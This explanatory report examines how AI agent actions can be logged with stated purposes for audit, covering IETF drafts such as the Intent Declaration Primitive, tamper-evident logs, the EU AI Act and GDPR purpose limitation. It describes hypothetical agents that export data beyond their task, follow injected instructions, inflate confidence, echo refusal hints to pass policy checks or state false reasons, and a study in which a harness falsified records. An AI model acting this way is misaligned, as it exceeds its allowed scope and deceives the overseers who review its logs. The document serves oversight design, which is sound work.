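# Recording the purpose of each AI agent action for later review

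## What it means to record a purpose for each action

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to pursue a task by taking actions through software tools. It can read files, search databases, send messages and spend money, often taking many steps to follow a single instruction. The software that runs the agent usually logs what the agent did and when, but rarely why. The reason matters to anyone who has to judge the agent's conduct later, because the same database query can be routine work or a misuse of personal data, depending on what it was for.

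A purpose record is a log entry that links one identified action to its stated purpose, so that a reviewer can judge the two together. The stated purpose is the reason a person or program gives for the action. Police forces and intelligence agencies already ask their staff for such reasons, but engineers are only beginning to work out the equivalent for AI agents.

### What an agent's log holds

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It describes how an agent works. A user or another system gives an instruction, and the agent's software passes it to a large language model with descriptions of the available tools and the results of any earlier steps. The model's output selects a tool, and the software invokes it and returns the result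 to the model as further context. The cycle repeats until the model's output or the software's logic ends it.

The model only produces text. The surrounding software, which engineers often call the harness, makes the tool call and records what happened. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that in every one, only the harness wrote that record.

An action, or tool call, is a short structured message. The specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026), which agents use to find and call external tools, gives a weather query as an example. The request contains the name of the tool, "get_weather", and one argument, the location "New York". The reply gives the temperature and cloud cover. Neither message includes a reason for the query.

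Ordinary logs follow the same pattern and hold who, what and when. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues sets a minimum for audit records:

- the agent's verified identifier
- the user or system it acts for, if there is one
- the resource or tool
- the action requested and whether the system allowed it
- the time and an identifier linking related events
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
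- any later withdrawal of access, with its cause

The list does not include purpose, although the draft describes the arrangement's aim as access at the right time "for the right reason". The nearest thing to a purpose in the draft is the "Mission", the task the agent receives from its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. A mission is typically a sentence or two of natural language, and the draft leaves open how to translate it into permissions.

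A working group of the task force adopted the text by Kasselman and colleagues, then replaced it with a successor in September 2026. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) points out that the successor's minimum fields also omit the arguments that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of an email.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked industry, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), how an agent might convey the intent of its actions and how to make sure agents log both in a form others can verify. The Intent Declaration Primitive, a proposed standard for AI agents, is one attempt at an answer.

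Deciding what to record as an action's purpose, and whether a reviewer should believe it, is probably harder than adding the record. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs and records the tool's name, its full arguments, the output, the time and the policy decision. The program added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while the model takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. A field for purpose would add little to that delay.

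### Permission and purpose

Permissions determine which actions an agent may take, but not what each action is for. A customer service agent needs access to customer records to handle complaints, and the access check would give the same result if the agent were looking up a celebrity's home address or compiling a mailing list.

Narrower permissions help only up to a point. Booth and colleagues ask how an organisation can limit an agent to the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions at deployment. In practice, the organisation has to grant enough access for the range of tasks that might come up, which is more than any one of them requires.

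Suppose a shop's manager tells an agent to refund $18 on order 4417. The agent makes three calls.

| Call | Within its permissions | Purpose in the log | Needed for the refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read order 4417 | Yes | Resolve customer request | Yes |
| Export 12,000 customer addresses | Yes | Resolve customer request | No |
| Refund $18 on order 4417 | Yes | Resolve customer request | Yes |

Nothing in this example breaks an access rule. The label is accurate for the session as a whole, which began with a customer's request, but it is too broad to distinguish the export from the calls before and after it. A reviewer might still notice the export by its size if the log kept the arguments or the output. Nian and colleagues describe logs that would not allow this check, because they record that an agent called a database but omit the query and the data it returned.

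Even a reviewer who spots the export cannot tell from the three rows what caused it, because several causes would leave the same rows. The model may have planned badly. Someone may have hidden an instruction in the order's notes, an attack called prompt injection. Or the shop's address tool may only be able to return the full list.

### Choices in designing a purpose record

Anyone who adds a purpose to the log must decide who states it, when, in what form, and what it is attached to.

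The principal could state the purpose. The manager's instruction is good evidence of the task because it predates the agent's actions and the agent had no part in writing it. But it covers the task, not the individual steps, and the manager never mentioned addresses. The surrounding software could instead copy a task label onto every call, which takes little work and is consistent, but produces the three identical entries in the table. The agent could also write a reason for each call. Only this arrangement is likely to produce something specific about the export, such as "check whether the customer has moved", but the agent is the party under review. Zhao wants anyone making a claim about an agent to name the writer of each record the claim relies on, because trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it.

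If the agent has to state its purpose before a call runs, a reviewer or a program can compare the purpose with the call and stop the call if they do not match. The agent also cannot adjust its reason to fit the result. A reason given afterwards can take account of what the agent found, but it can also be an excuse. The record should include failed attempts as well. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy, rewrites the message and sends it with a person's approval. If the log contains only the final email, a reviewer cannot tell whether the agent followed the policy or found a way around it. Similarly, if an agent changed its stated purpose between a refusal and a second try, the change would be informative, but a reviewer could see it only if the log kept both versions.

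A purpose is usually recorded as free text, a choice from a menu, or a reference to a task, such as a ticket number. Free text can hold detail that no menu anticipates, but a program cannot easily check it against a rule. Menu entries suit mechanical checks of what Nian and colleagues call structural policies, such as a rule that a certain tool requires a user's prior approval. Such a check can find that the action complied, that it violated the rule, or that the record is insufficient to decide. If the log's design omits one field, a whole class of rules can become impossible to check, however many events the log contains. Menus also have a weakness, since a broad option like "resolve customer request" will fit nearly anything. A task reference contains little information by itself, but it leads the reviewer to the manager's original words, which mention one order and one sum.

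Attachment, or binding, means linking the purpose to the action so that nobody can swap or alter either unnoticed. Zhao illustrates the parallel problem for approvals with a constructed case of a firm whose agent emails documents. The firm's policy requires a person to approve each external email that carries a file in advance, through a separate authorization server, and the approval must include the recipient's name and a digital fingerprint of the file. One email passes because the recipient and file match in the server's approval, the agent's log and the mail gateway's log. Another went to a press address after somebody confirmed it in the agent's chat window. The agent's log contains that confirmation, but the email violates the policy because the server holds no approval for it.

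Purposes could work in the same way. A purpose bound to the whole session would cover the address export by default, but if the purpose were bound to the refund tool, order 4417 and $18, the export would need its own reason. However, requiring a new reason for every call could well produce boilerplate, just as people who must confirm every action may start to approve automatically. Zhao accepts one approval for a defined batch of documents partly to avoid such automatic approval.

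### Protecting the record from alteration

Binding is of little use if someone can edit the log afterwards. In a tamper-evident log, each entry carries a cryptographic digest of the one before it. A digest, or hash, is a short string computed from a piece of data by a standard formula, and any change to the data changes the string. In the agent authorization system *aiAuthZ* (2026), each row's digest is *h*ₙ = SHA-256(*h*ₙ₋₁, *n*, *content*ₙ), where SHA-256 is the formula, *h*ₙ₋₁ is the previous row's digest and *n* is the row's number. If someone deletes the export from the middle of the refund session, a program that recomputes the chain from the start will find that the next row no longer matches the one before it. A person with full control of the log could recompute every later digest too, so operators can deposit the latest one with an outside party. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the technique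 to much earlier work by Haber and Stornetta on time-stamping documents. Kasselman and colleagues require agents' audit records to be tamper-evident. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, with the first duties applying from December 2027, but it does not prescribe cryptographic protection, as *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes.

These measures protect the record from alteration but don't make it true. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the record that a coding agent's harness keeps, then made the harness falsify the record. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs. A false purpose would also pass, because it would already be false when it was first written.

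As a remedy, Dai and colleagues kept a second ledger, outside the harness, of everything that passed between harness and model, and compared it with the harness's own record in both directions. In one set of runs, for which they had fixed every rule in advance, the comparison exposed 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. This would help with purpose records, but only in part. A second ledger could show that the model produced the words "check whether the customer has moved", and a database could show that 12,000 addresses left it, but neither could show that the words explain the export.

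### What a reviewer can ask

**Is the purpose allowed?** To answer this, a reviewer needs the stated purpose and the version of the policy in force at the time. "Resolve customer request" would pass under almost any customer service policy. The check is easy to automate, especially when purposes are chosen from a menu, but it doesn't evaluate the action itself.

To judge whether an action serves its recorded purpose, a reviewer needs the call's arguments, its output, the original task and some idea of how people normally do such work. A program can check part of this, such as whether the refund names the same order as the manager's instruction, but most of it takes judgement. Reading one order clearly helps with a refund on that order, and exporting every customer's address clearly does not, but a request for the customer's last ten orders would be open to argument. Gaps in the record do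 not automatically count against the agent. In Zhao's scheme, a missing record leaves a question undecidable, because something may have happened without being logged.

Showing that a recorded purpose was the real reason for an action requires evidence of what led to the action, which a log of actions does not contain. Zhao holds that even complete records cannot establish what the approving person understood or intended. A model's stated reason raises a similar difficulty because it is also part of the model's output.

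Readers are also poor at noticing how much they rely on such output. Dai and colleagues had AI models from three vendors examine agents' records and cite their evidence. The examiners overstated the share of their evidence that rested on anything beyond the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points. One examiner was asked only what had happened in the runs with an invented sentence, and all 14 times it quoted that sentence as the agent's own report. Finding out whether AI models state their real reasons therefore requires experiments on the models.

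The three questions can have different answers for the same call. Reading order 4417 has an allowed purpose and serves it, but the agent may still have read the order because a planted instruction told it to collect the customer's details. For an $18 refund that went to the right person, a shop might reasonably stop at the first two questions. It has more reason to ask the third when whoever supplies the explanation can predict which explanations will be accepted.

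## The Intent Declaration Primitive, a proposed standard for AI agents

The Intent Declaration Primitive is a proposed data format in which an AI agent states, before each action, the action's goal and why the agent chose that action. In *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems*, Sato (2026) argues that access tokens establish what an agent may do, but no existing standard records the agent's reasons for doing it.

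Tom Sato, of the Japanese company MyAuberge, submitted the proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force as an individual. Anyone can submit such a draft, which lapses after six months unless renewed, and publication does not imply the task force's endorsement. The words "Standards Track" in the header show Sato's aim. Version 03, dated 24 May 2026, lapsed in November, but Sato had already published version 05, dated 30 June, which expires on 30 December 2026. No working group has adopted the proposal, unlike the draft by Kasselman and colleagues.

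The declaration also appears to have no public implementation. *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), a companion draft from August, mentions an independent test at a task force hackathon, but that test covered how programs assemble log entries into blocks, not the declaration.

### What the agent declares

Sato places a program called the Governing Enforcement Component between the agent and everything the agent acts on. The component applies the policy and keeps the log. The agent sends it a request for every action, and the component rejects any request without a declaration.

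The declaration names the requested action and the "governed object" it concerns, such as a booking or a payment. It also includes identifiers for the agent's authorisation token and, if there is one, the mission the agent is working on. A reviewer can use these identifiers to trace the action back to the permission and the task.

The declared goal is free text of up to 500 characters, and several steps may share one goal. The reasoning basis combines a description of up to 1,000 characters with a type from a menu. Version 03 defines six types:

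- RULE_BASED: the agent is applying a fixed rule, such as confirming a booking once payment arrives
- INFERENCE: the agent judged from the context that the action is right
- INSTRUCTION: a person, or an agent with higher authority, told it to act
- UNCERTAINTY_REDUCTION: it needs information before it can choose its next step
- MISSION_STAGE: the action moves the mission to its next stage
- RETRY_CONTINUATION: it is trying again after a refusal or failure

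These types describe how the agent arrived at the action more than what the action is for. The type "INSTRUCTION" gives no information about a payment's purpose, so a reviewer has to read the free text to find it.

The agent also reports its confidence that the action is appropriate, from 0 to 1, and whether human judgement is required. If the agent reports that it is, the component pauses the session until a person responds, even if the policy would have permitted the action.

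In version 03 of the draft, simpler agents may use a thin declaration that leaves out the goal, the reasoning basis and the confidence. The component then records the reasoning as "UNSPECIFIED" and the confidence as 0.5. Sato recommends full declarations for high-risk actions and lets operators refuse thin ones, but a log can still conform to the draft while containing actions with no stated purpose.

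### From declaration to verification

A permitted action passes through five stages:

1. The component checks the declaration's form and identifiers, signs it and writes it to the log.
2. It evaluates the request against the operator's policy, written in Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services.
3. The action runs, and the component logs the state of the governed object before and after.
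4. A further entry joins the declaration to its outcome.
5. The component compares the declared action with the executed one and logs a match or a gap.

If the policy denies the request, the component logs the denial and keeps the declaration. Sato gives the example of an agent that tries to make a payment on the basis of INFERENCE. The policy denies it, so the agent tries again as a RETRY_CONTINUATION, explains that the amount exceeds what it may pay by itself, and asks for a person's approval. Once the person approves, the agent submits a third declaration with the type INSTRUCTION and a reference to the approval, and the payment goes through. All three declarations stay in the log, so a reviewer can see that the agent asked a person for approval instead of trying to get around the denial.

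An agent that retries must state what the policy refused, what has changed since and why the new attempt should succeed. The component counts earlier refusals from the log and ignores any count the agent supplies. The count covers one action within one session, so it would restart at zero if the agent switched to an action with a different name.

### A declaration for the address export

Suppose the agent in the refund example exported the 12,000 addresses to check whether the customer had moved. Its declaration might look like this (timestamps and some identifiers omitted):

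| Field | Entry for the export | What the component checks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested action | ExportAddresses | Whether the policy permits it, and later whether the same action ran |
| Governed object | Customer directory | Whether it matches the token |
| Authorisation token | Token for the customer directory | Whether the identifier matches the token presented |
| Mission | The manager's refund task | Whether it matches the mission in the token, if the token names one |
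| Step | 2 | Whether the number is higher than the last |
| Declared goal | "Refund $18 on order 4417" | Form and length |
| Reasoning type | UNCERTAINTY_REDUCTION | Form |
| Reasoning description | "Check whether the customer has moved before refunding" | Form and length |
| Confidence | 0.9 | Whether it lies between 0 and 1 |
| Human judgement needed | None | Whether to pause for a person |

This is more useful than the ordinary log, where all three calls were labeled "resolve customer request". A reviewer can now see that the agent was looking for one customer's address but requested an export of the whole directory, and can ask the shop's engineers about the mismatch.

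The size of the export is missing, however. None of the declaration's required fields holds an action's arguments, and inputs and outputs are optional in the result entry. The result entry must include the object's state before and after the action, which suits Sato's examples of bookings and payments. But an export leaves the directory unchanged, so the two states would presumably be identical. An operator who wanted the log to include the 12,000 figure would have to add it.

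The table also assumes that the shop gave the agent a token for the whole directory, because the export was within the agent's permissions. Each of Sato's tokens covers a single governed object. If the shop had issued one for order 4417 alone, the component would have rejected a declaration that named the directory, whatever the stated purpose, so the narrow token would have been more useful for this export than the purpose was.

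### What the guarantees cover

Sato writes that, in a conforming implementation, logging the declaration first makes it "structurally impossible" to fabricate an intent afterwards. This limited claim seems right, because the component signs the declaration before it evaluates the policy, and the agent cannot write to the log directly.

How much an outsider can rely on this depends on where the component runs, and Sato allows three levels. At the lowest, it is a library inside the agent's own software, with a signing key that the application manages. At the middle level, it is a separate process whose key the agent cannot reach. At the highest, it runs in hardware that can prove which software it is running. Even then, the harness passes the model's words to the component and could change them on the way. A harness produced Dai and colleagues' falsified records, which passed every hash check.

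Sato concedes in the draft's security considerations, under the heading "IDP as Declaration, Not Proof", that logging a reason before acting does not make it true. Sato argues that an agent that acts against its declaration leaves a visible inconsistency, and that the final comparison detects this automatically.

The comparison covers much less than that reply suggests, because the component only checks whether the declared action and the executed action have identical names. In the example both are "ExportAddresses", so the log would show a match. The component doesn't compare the goal, the reasoning or the arguments. If an agent declared a refund with $18 in mind and then issued one for $1,800, that would also match.

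The agent submits the action and the declaration in a single request, and Sato requires the action's name to match in both. A later mismatch therefore indicates that something went wrong between the request and its execution. Sato says the cause could be an implementation error, interference with the agent after submission, or an agent exploiting the short delay before execution. An operator would want to know about any of these, but checking for a mismatch does not detect an agent that names its action correctly and gives a false reason for it.

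Sato's documents differ on how serious a mismatch is. Under version 03, a mismatch is critical and halts the session until a person deals with it. In version 05, Sato asks only for a warning, but the companion draft on audit records, written seven weeks later, again classes a mismatch as critical.

Sato leaves it to people to judge whether an export serves a refund. In the companion draft, Sato gives designated auditors read-only access to the log and a signed summary of every session, and bars them from approving an agent's escalated requests. Regulators and accounting firms can receive temporary access. Sato gives these reviewers no criteria for deciding whether a stated goal fits an action. A declaration can carry a flag that hides it from the designated auditors, but not from external ones, and the operator must document the restriction.

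### Answers that earn permission

The declaration informs reviewers, and the policy can also use it to decide whether an action runs. One sample policy in version 03 permits a payment when the declared reasoning type is INSTRUCTION. The agent chooses the type, so the rule permits a payment by any agent that declares INSTRUCTION. Sato requires the description to identify where the instruction came from, but the component's listed checks do not include verifying that the instruction exists.

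Even an honest agent can pass the policy check when it shouldn't. If someone had hidden a line in the order's notes asking for a $900 refund, the model might well mistake it for an instruction and report it as one. Another sample policy, which lets an agent close a booking when its confidence is at least 0.8, has the same weakness.

A stricter policy could use records the component already has. In Sato's payment example, the agent's final declaration cites a person's decision, which the component has recorded. A rule that compared the payment with that record would be harder to satisfy with a false statement.

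Version 05 drops the sample policies but still lets policies use the declared type and confidence. It also makes refusals more informative by requiring the component to tell the agent which fields of its declaration, "if changed, would produce PERMIT". Sato's sample guidance gives the required confidence as "0.75 or above", but the security considerations in the same version forbid guidance that reveals policy thresholds.

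Informative refusals are meant to save computation. Sato argues that agents waste a great deal of it by repeating requests without knowing why they failed, although neither version gives a figure. But a hint that spares an honest agent a wasted attempt also gives a dishonest agent an answer to copy. Under version 05, a retrying agent should explain what has changed, citing either a field named in the refusal or an observable change in its situation, but repeating the hint might be enough. An explanation that is too vague produces a warning, but the request can still proceed.

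If an agent declared a confidence of 0.6, was refused, and declared 0.8 a moment later with no new information, the log would at least record both numbers for a reviewer to question.

Sato addresses inflated confidence directly in version 05. Over a window of at least ten declarations, the component calculates

*r* = (refusals + pauses for human judgement) / (declarations with confidence of 0.8 or more)

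and logs a warning if *r* exceeds 0.40, a default the operator can change. Take an agent that declares 0.9 ten times. If the policy refuses five of the requests, *r* is 0.5 and the component issues a warning. If the inflated figure gets all ten requests through, *r* is 0 and nothing happens. The measure can only detect inflation that fails.

Under Sato's other, stronger safeguard, implementations must not grant elevated privileges on declared confidence alone, and should combine that confidence with the agent's history of refusals and a score for its past behaviour. Version 05 has no equivalent rule for the declared reasoning type, so an operator could still write the INSTRUCTION policy and conform.

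### Taking the purpose from the principal

Other designs avoid some of these problems by getting the purpose from the person who wants the work done. Sato describes two such designs and presents the declaration as a complement to both.

In Williams's intent-bound authorization, a person signs an envelope that limits what the agent may do before the session begins. Sato cites the scheme by what appears to be a British patent application number. McGuinness's mission-bound authorization ties the agent's tokens to a declared mission, so the agent's authority depends on the mission remaining valid. If an operator combines mission-bound authorization with Sato's system, the component refuses all further actions when the mission is suspended, fails or is abandoned.

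If the shop's manager had signed an envelope for "a refund of up to $18 on order 4417", the export would have fallen outside it, and nobody would have had to assess the agent's honesty. An envelope for "dealing with the customer's complaint" would have helped much less, because somebody would then have to decide whether that includes exporting addresses. Both designs depend on translating ordinary language into permissions well, which is the problem Kasselman and colleagues leave open.

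A signed task does not include the reasons for individual steps, so a reviewer would ideally have both the manager's words and the agent's reason for each call. Sato's mission field links the two, but the component checks only that the identifiers match. The automated checkers discussed later compare the agent's goal with the text of the mission.

Sato gave the principal a larger role in version 05. Before a session starts, a person or operator can authorise a statement of the expected outcome, which the component checks and signs. One class of agents cannot act without this statement. If the principal has only given an instruction in ordinary language, the component can derive the statement from it, keeping up to 2,000 characters of the original and noting anything it had to leave out. The person must then acknowledge the result. In the refund example, this would preserve the manager's request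 next to the agent's declarations. The component would also check that the authorised statement covered the object of each action, which gives it another chance to stop an export from the customer directory. An attacker might plant text in the original instruction, so Sato tells implementers to treat it as untrusted.

When one agent delegates work to another, it has to pass on the principal's purpose along with the task. The *Intent Provenance Protocol* (2026), an Internet-Draft from March, records human intent in signed tokens and prevents any derived token from exceeding the scope of its parent, so the second agent's task can be no broader than the first's.

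*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) takes the user's intent from prompts and approvals. The user-facing system records these, the agent records its decisions and actions, and the outside service records what it carried out. Shared identifiers link the records. In the paper's example, a user asks for a cheap flight and receives a non-cancellable business-class ticket after the request passes through a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent. With linked records, the user could find out which of the three agents was at fault and perhaps claim a refund.

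This arrangement has an advantage over Sato's because it doesn't depend on the agent's account of its own purpose. Kühlewind and Birkholz also want the records stored logically separate from the agent, since an agent's records of itself will not alone convince a third party. However, the reason for any particular step would still have to come from the agent or be inferred. Their architecture is for review after the event and does not cover live enforcement.

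The Intent Declaration Primitive is also an individual draft, from September 2026. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, by Kühlewind, Birkholz and Dingle, had earlier proposed a working group to develop common audit records for AI agents. The task force declined Kühlewind's request for a session on that proposal on 6 July 2026.

### Purpose in other logging formats

Most of the competing drafts focus on what happened. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies a log format whose mandatory fields include the agent, the type of action, the outcome and whether the entry was written before, during or after the action. High-risk systems must write an entry before any action that changes something outside the agent, such as sending a message. Sharif's reason, similar to Sato's, is that a log written afterwards cannot prove that a policy check took place first. No mandatory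 field is specifically for the action's purpose. The format has an optional free-text field for a reason, but it is for a person who overrides the agent.

Mih, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Accountability*, group the evidence about an action under four questions: whether the agent had permission, which person authorised the action, what the agent did, and whether the software enforced the rules correctly. None of these covers why the agent acted, although Sato had published the declaration format only months before. The list is open to additions, and the draft mentions the origin of an agent's beliefs as a natural one. According to the draft, registering a record with an outside service proves that a signed claim existed at a certain time, but not that the claim is true or the log is complete.

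Two drafts from July 2026 include ways to record an agent's reasons. *Agent Interaction & Delegation Protocol (AIDP)* (Vandoulas, 2026) links the results of actions to the agent's reasoning and adds points at which a person must approve. *LIP-4D* (2026) carries short claims about intent, with supporting evidence, and deliberately excludes the model's private chain of thought, the working text it produces before its answer. Short claims are easier to review than a full chain of thought, but they leave the reviewer with less material to check them against.

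A developer using any of these formats would need a way to send the declaration with the action. The Model Context Protocol has no standard field for an action's purpose, and Sato leaves the method of sending it to implementers, so a developer who uses the protocol would have to decide where to put the declaration and how the tool's log should refer to it. Without that reference, the shop's address server would record a request for 12,000 addresses with nothing to connect it to a refund.

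Trace identifiers, which systems pass along with requests so that engineers can match up their logs, would supply that connection. They show which events belong together, but not why they happened. Kühlewind and Birkholz regard the World Wide Web Consortium's standard for passing them as a possible basis, but say it needs extending to cover identity, delegation and authorisation. A field for the stated purpose would have to be added as well.

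### What Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires

Sato presents the declaration as a way to comply with Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which covers logging by high-risk AI systems. As Sharif quotes it, such systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. These are events relevant to identifying risks, monitoring the product once it is on the market and overseeing its operation. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, which must record the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

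These requirements do not mention reasons for individual actions. Version 03 nevertheless calls a declaration of intent at each step "the technical specification that satisfies this requirement". Such declarations might help a company explain an incident to a regulator, but the company could satisfy the article with an event log that contained no stated purposes. Sato adds that the draft is not legal advice.

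According to Mih and colleagues, an amendment to the Act known as the AI Omnibus has postponed the logging duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. Sharif's draft, from August 2026, still gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Act applies in full.

The shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants generally would, but Article 12 still would not require a record of why it opened each applicant's file.

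## Purpose limitation in European data protection law

Although the AI Act does not require reasons for individual actions, organisations in the EU have long had to state why they collect personal data. The rule of purpose limitation bars them from using the data in ways incompatible with the purposes they specified. The rule goes back to a 1995 directive and is now part of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Regulators and courts have therefore had years to work out how precise a purpose must be, a question Sato's draft leaves to whoever reads the log.

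The GDPR applies to an AI agent's actions whenever they involve information about identifiable people. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. If the shop in the refund example sells to customers in the EU, it is the controller and is responsible for what its agent does.

### The wording of Article 5(1)(b)

The article allows an organisation to collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids further processing in ways incompatible with those purposes.

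The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explains the three adjectives in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), a judgment about a Hungarian internet provider. "Specified" means that the controller has identified the purpose by the time it collects the data. "Explicit" means that the controller has stated the purpose clearly. "Legitimate" means, among other things, that the purpose makes the processing lawful under one of the six grounds in Article 6(1), such as consent, a contract with the person or a task in the public interest.

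The second part of the rule is looser, because a new purpose can differ from the old one without being incompatible with it. The Article 29 Working Party (2013), in which the EU's data protection authorities met until 2018, described the rule as a balance between predictability and a practical need for flexibility. If neither consent nor a suitable law covers the new purpose, Article 6(4) requires the controller to consider, among other things:

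- any link between the original purpose and the new one
- the context of the collection, especially the relationship between the person and the controller
- the nature of the data, such as whether they concern health or criminal convictions
- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes

The article does not weight these factors. In *Digi*, the CJEU read them as requiring a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the original purpose and the later use, which must also stay within people's legitimate expectations. Scientific research, statistics and archiving in the public interest count as compatible if the controller applies suitable safeguards.

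Article 5(2) puts the burden of proof on the controller, which must be able to demonstrate that it has followed these principles. A shop that cannot explain an export of its customers' addresses therefore has a legal problem even if nobody can show that the export had an improper purpose.

### One purpose for many actions

The GDPR defines processing as "any operation or set of operations" on personal data, and its examples include retrieval and consultation. Reading order 4417 is therefore processing and needs a purpose. But the words "set of operations" allow a controller to state one purpose for a whole activity, and in practice controllers do. Article 30 requires most controllers to keep a written record of their processing activities and the purposes of each. The shop's record might contain a single line, "handling orders, complaints and refunds", that covers every call its agent makes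 in a year. Police forces have a stricter duty under a separate EU directive, which requires their logs to show the justification for each consultation.

The purpose belongs to the processing activity, whatever tools the controller uses. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), published by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), describes agents as a means of carrying out processing. An agent can work on several processing activities, and each activity can also involve other software and people. If a shop uses the same agent to handle refunds and sort job applications, a single purpose for the agent would fit poorly.

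Even when a purpose is broad, the data minimisation rule in Article 5(1)(c) limits personal data to what is necessary for that purpose. This is the rule the address export most clearly breaks. Checking an address is a normal part of handling a refund, so the purpose is probably compatible, but the agent exported 12,000 addresses when it needed only one.

The effect of minimisation depends, however, on how the purpose is worded. If the shop had given its purpose as "improving our service", it could argue that a study of where all its customers live was necessary.

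### How specific the purpose must be

The Working Party gave its fullest guidance on how specific a purpose must be in Opinion 03/2013. A purpose must be detailed enough for a reader to tell which processing it covers and which it does not. The opinion lists "improving users' experience", "marketing purposes", "IT-security purposes" and "future research" as purposes that will usually be too vague without more detail. A company could probably fit almost any use of customer data under one of these.

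The necessary detail varies with the situation. The opinion calls for less detail from a local shop with limited information about its customers than from a large retailer that analyses purchases across Europe. It also warns controllers against using one broad purpose to justify several activities that are only remotely related. The opinion was never binding, and its test leaves much room for disagreement.

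The French regulator, the CNIL, applied similar reasoning in January 2019, when it fined Google €50 million after two campaign groups complained on behalf of about 10,000 people. The CNIL examined what Google told users who created an account while setting up an Android phone. Google said it used their data for purposes such as providing personalised content and advertising, keeping its products secure, and developing its services. The CNIL found these descriptions too generic for a company that combined data from about twenty services, and found that users had to go through several documents to learn more. It also held that users had not validly consented to personalised advertising, because their consent was neither specific nor properly informed. France's highest administrative court upheld the fine in 2020.

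The decision rested on the duty to inform people and the need for a legal basis, not on Article 5(1)(b). It still suggests that the more a company does with the data, the more precise it has to be about its purposes.

**Latvian tax requests.** In *Valsts ieņēmumu dienests* (C-175/20), decided in February 2022, the Latvian tax authority had ordered a company that ran a classified advertising website to supply data on customers selling cars. The company could give the authority direct access or send the data every month. A Latvian statute obliged such companies to provide information about advertisers on request. Mikiver and Siitam (2024) write in *Data-driven Public Administration and the GDPR* that the authority wanted to find out which advertisers might be breaking tax law and was not prosecuting any particular offence.

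The CJEU held that the GDPR applied despite the tax statute, but it did not forbid such requests. Wahl's *CJEU Rules on Scope of GDPR for Tax Authority Requests* (2022) summarises the conditions: the data must be necessary for the specific purposes of the request and cover no longer a period than those purposes strictly require. The law firm Horten's *EU judgment tax authorities must comply with GDPR in connection with controls* adds that the authority may not collect data indiscriminately. The Belgian law firm Eubelius' note *Information requested by the tax authorities* (2022) warns that companies which hand over data without examining the request risk breaking the GDPR themselves.

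Mikiver and Siitam regret that the Court did not make clear how detailed the statute had to be. On their reading, a general statute may provide an adequate basis if the authority gives fuller reasons in each request. A purpose record is similar, in that an agent's permissions are also broad and recording a specific reason for each request could make up for some of that breadth.

**Digi's test database.** After a server failure in April 2018, Digi, one of Hungary's leading internet and television providers, copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database and then forgot to delete the copy. In September 2019 an "ethical hacker" accessed data on around 322,000 people, told Digi and sent it a line from the test database as proof. Digi fixed the fault and reported the breach. The Hungarian regulator fined it 100 million forint, about €248,000, for keeping the copy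 for nearly 18 months with no purpose.

Digi had collected the data to conclude and perform subscription contracts. It argued that the copy served the same purpose because it kept customers' data accessible until engineers had corrected the errors. The regulator replied that running tests and correcting errors was a separate purpose. The CJEU relied on the Hungarian court's account that the copy was made for tests and error correction, and considered the factors in Article 6(4). The table shows the CJEU's remarks alongside a hypothetical case in which Digi sells the same data to an advertiser.

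| Factor | Copying the data to test and correct errors | Selling the data to an advertiser |
|---|---|---|
| Link with the contracts | Specific, since errors could disrupt the service customers paid for | Weak |
| Context | Within customers' legitimate expectations | Customers would hardly expect it |
| Nature of the data | No sign that any were sensitive | The same data |
| Consequences | No sign that the copying itself did harm | Unwanted contact, and possibly further resale |
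| Safeguards | No sign that they were inadequate | Digi loses control of the data |

The Court left the last three points for the Hungarian court to verify, which was sensible because an outsider had gained access to the copy. It concluded that purpose limitation did not rule out the test database if the new use was compatible. However, keeping the database after the tests breached the separate rule on storage limitation, and the Court held that Digi's explanation, that this was an oversight, was irrelevant.

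Neither the regulator nor the Court objected to concluding and performing contracts as a purpose, although it is broad. The Court was stricter about the later use, asking what the copy was for and whether that reason still held. A purpose record reading "correct the subscriber database after the April server failure" would have shown when the purpose ended, which "performing contracts" could not.

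*Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21), decided by the CJEU in October 2024, began as a civil lawsuit in Austria by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems. According to the National Law Review, Schrems complained partly that Meta personalised advertising using sensitive data from outside Facebook, including data related to political beliefs and sexual orientation, without a proper legal basis. The CJEU held that storing users' data for an unlimited period for targeted advertising interfered disproportionately with their rights. Data minimisation also prevented Meta from using everything it had gathered, on and off the platform, without a time limit or any distinction between types of data. Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public discussion, but this did not entitle Meta to process other data about it.

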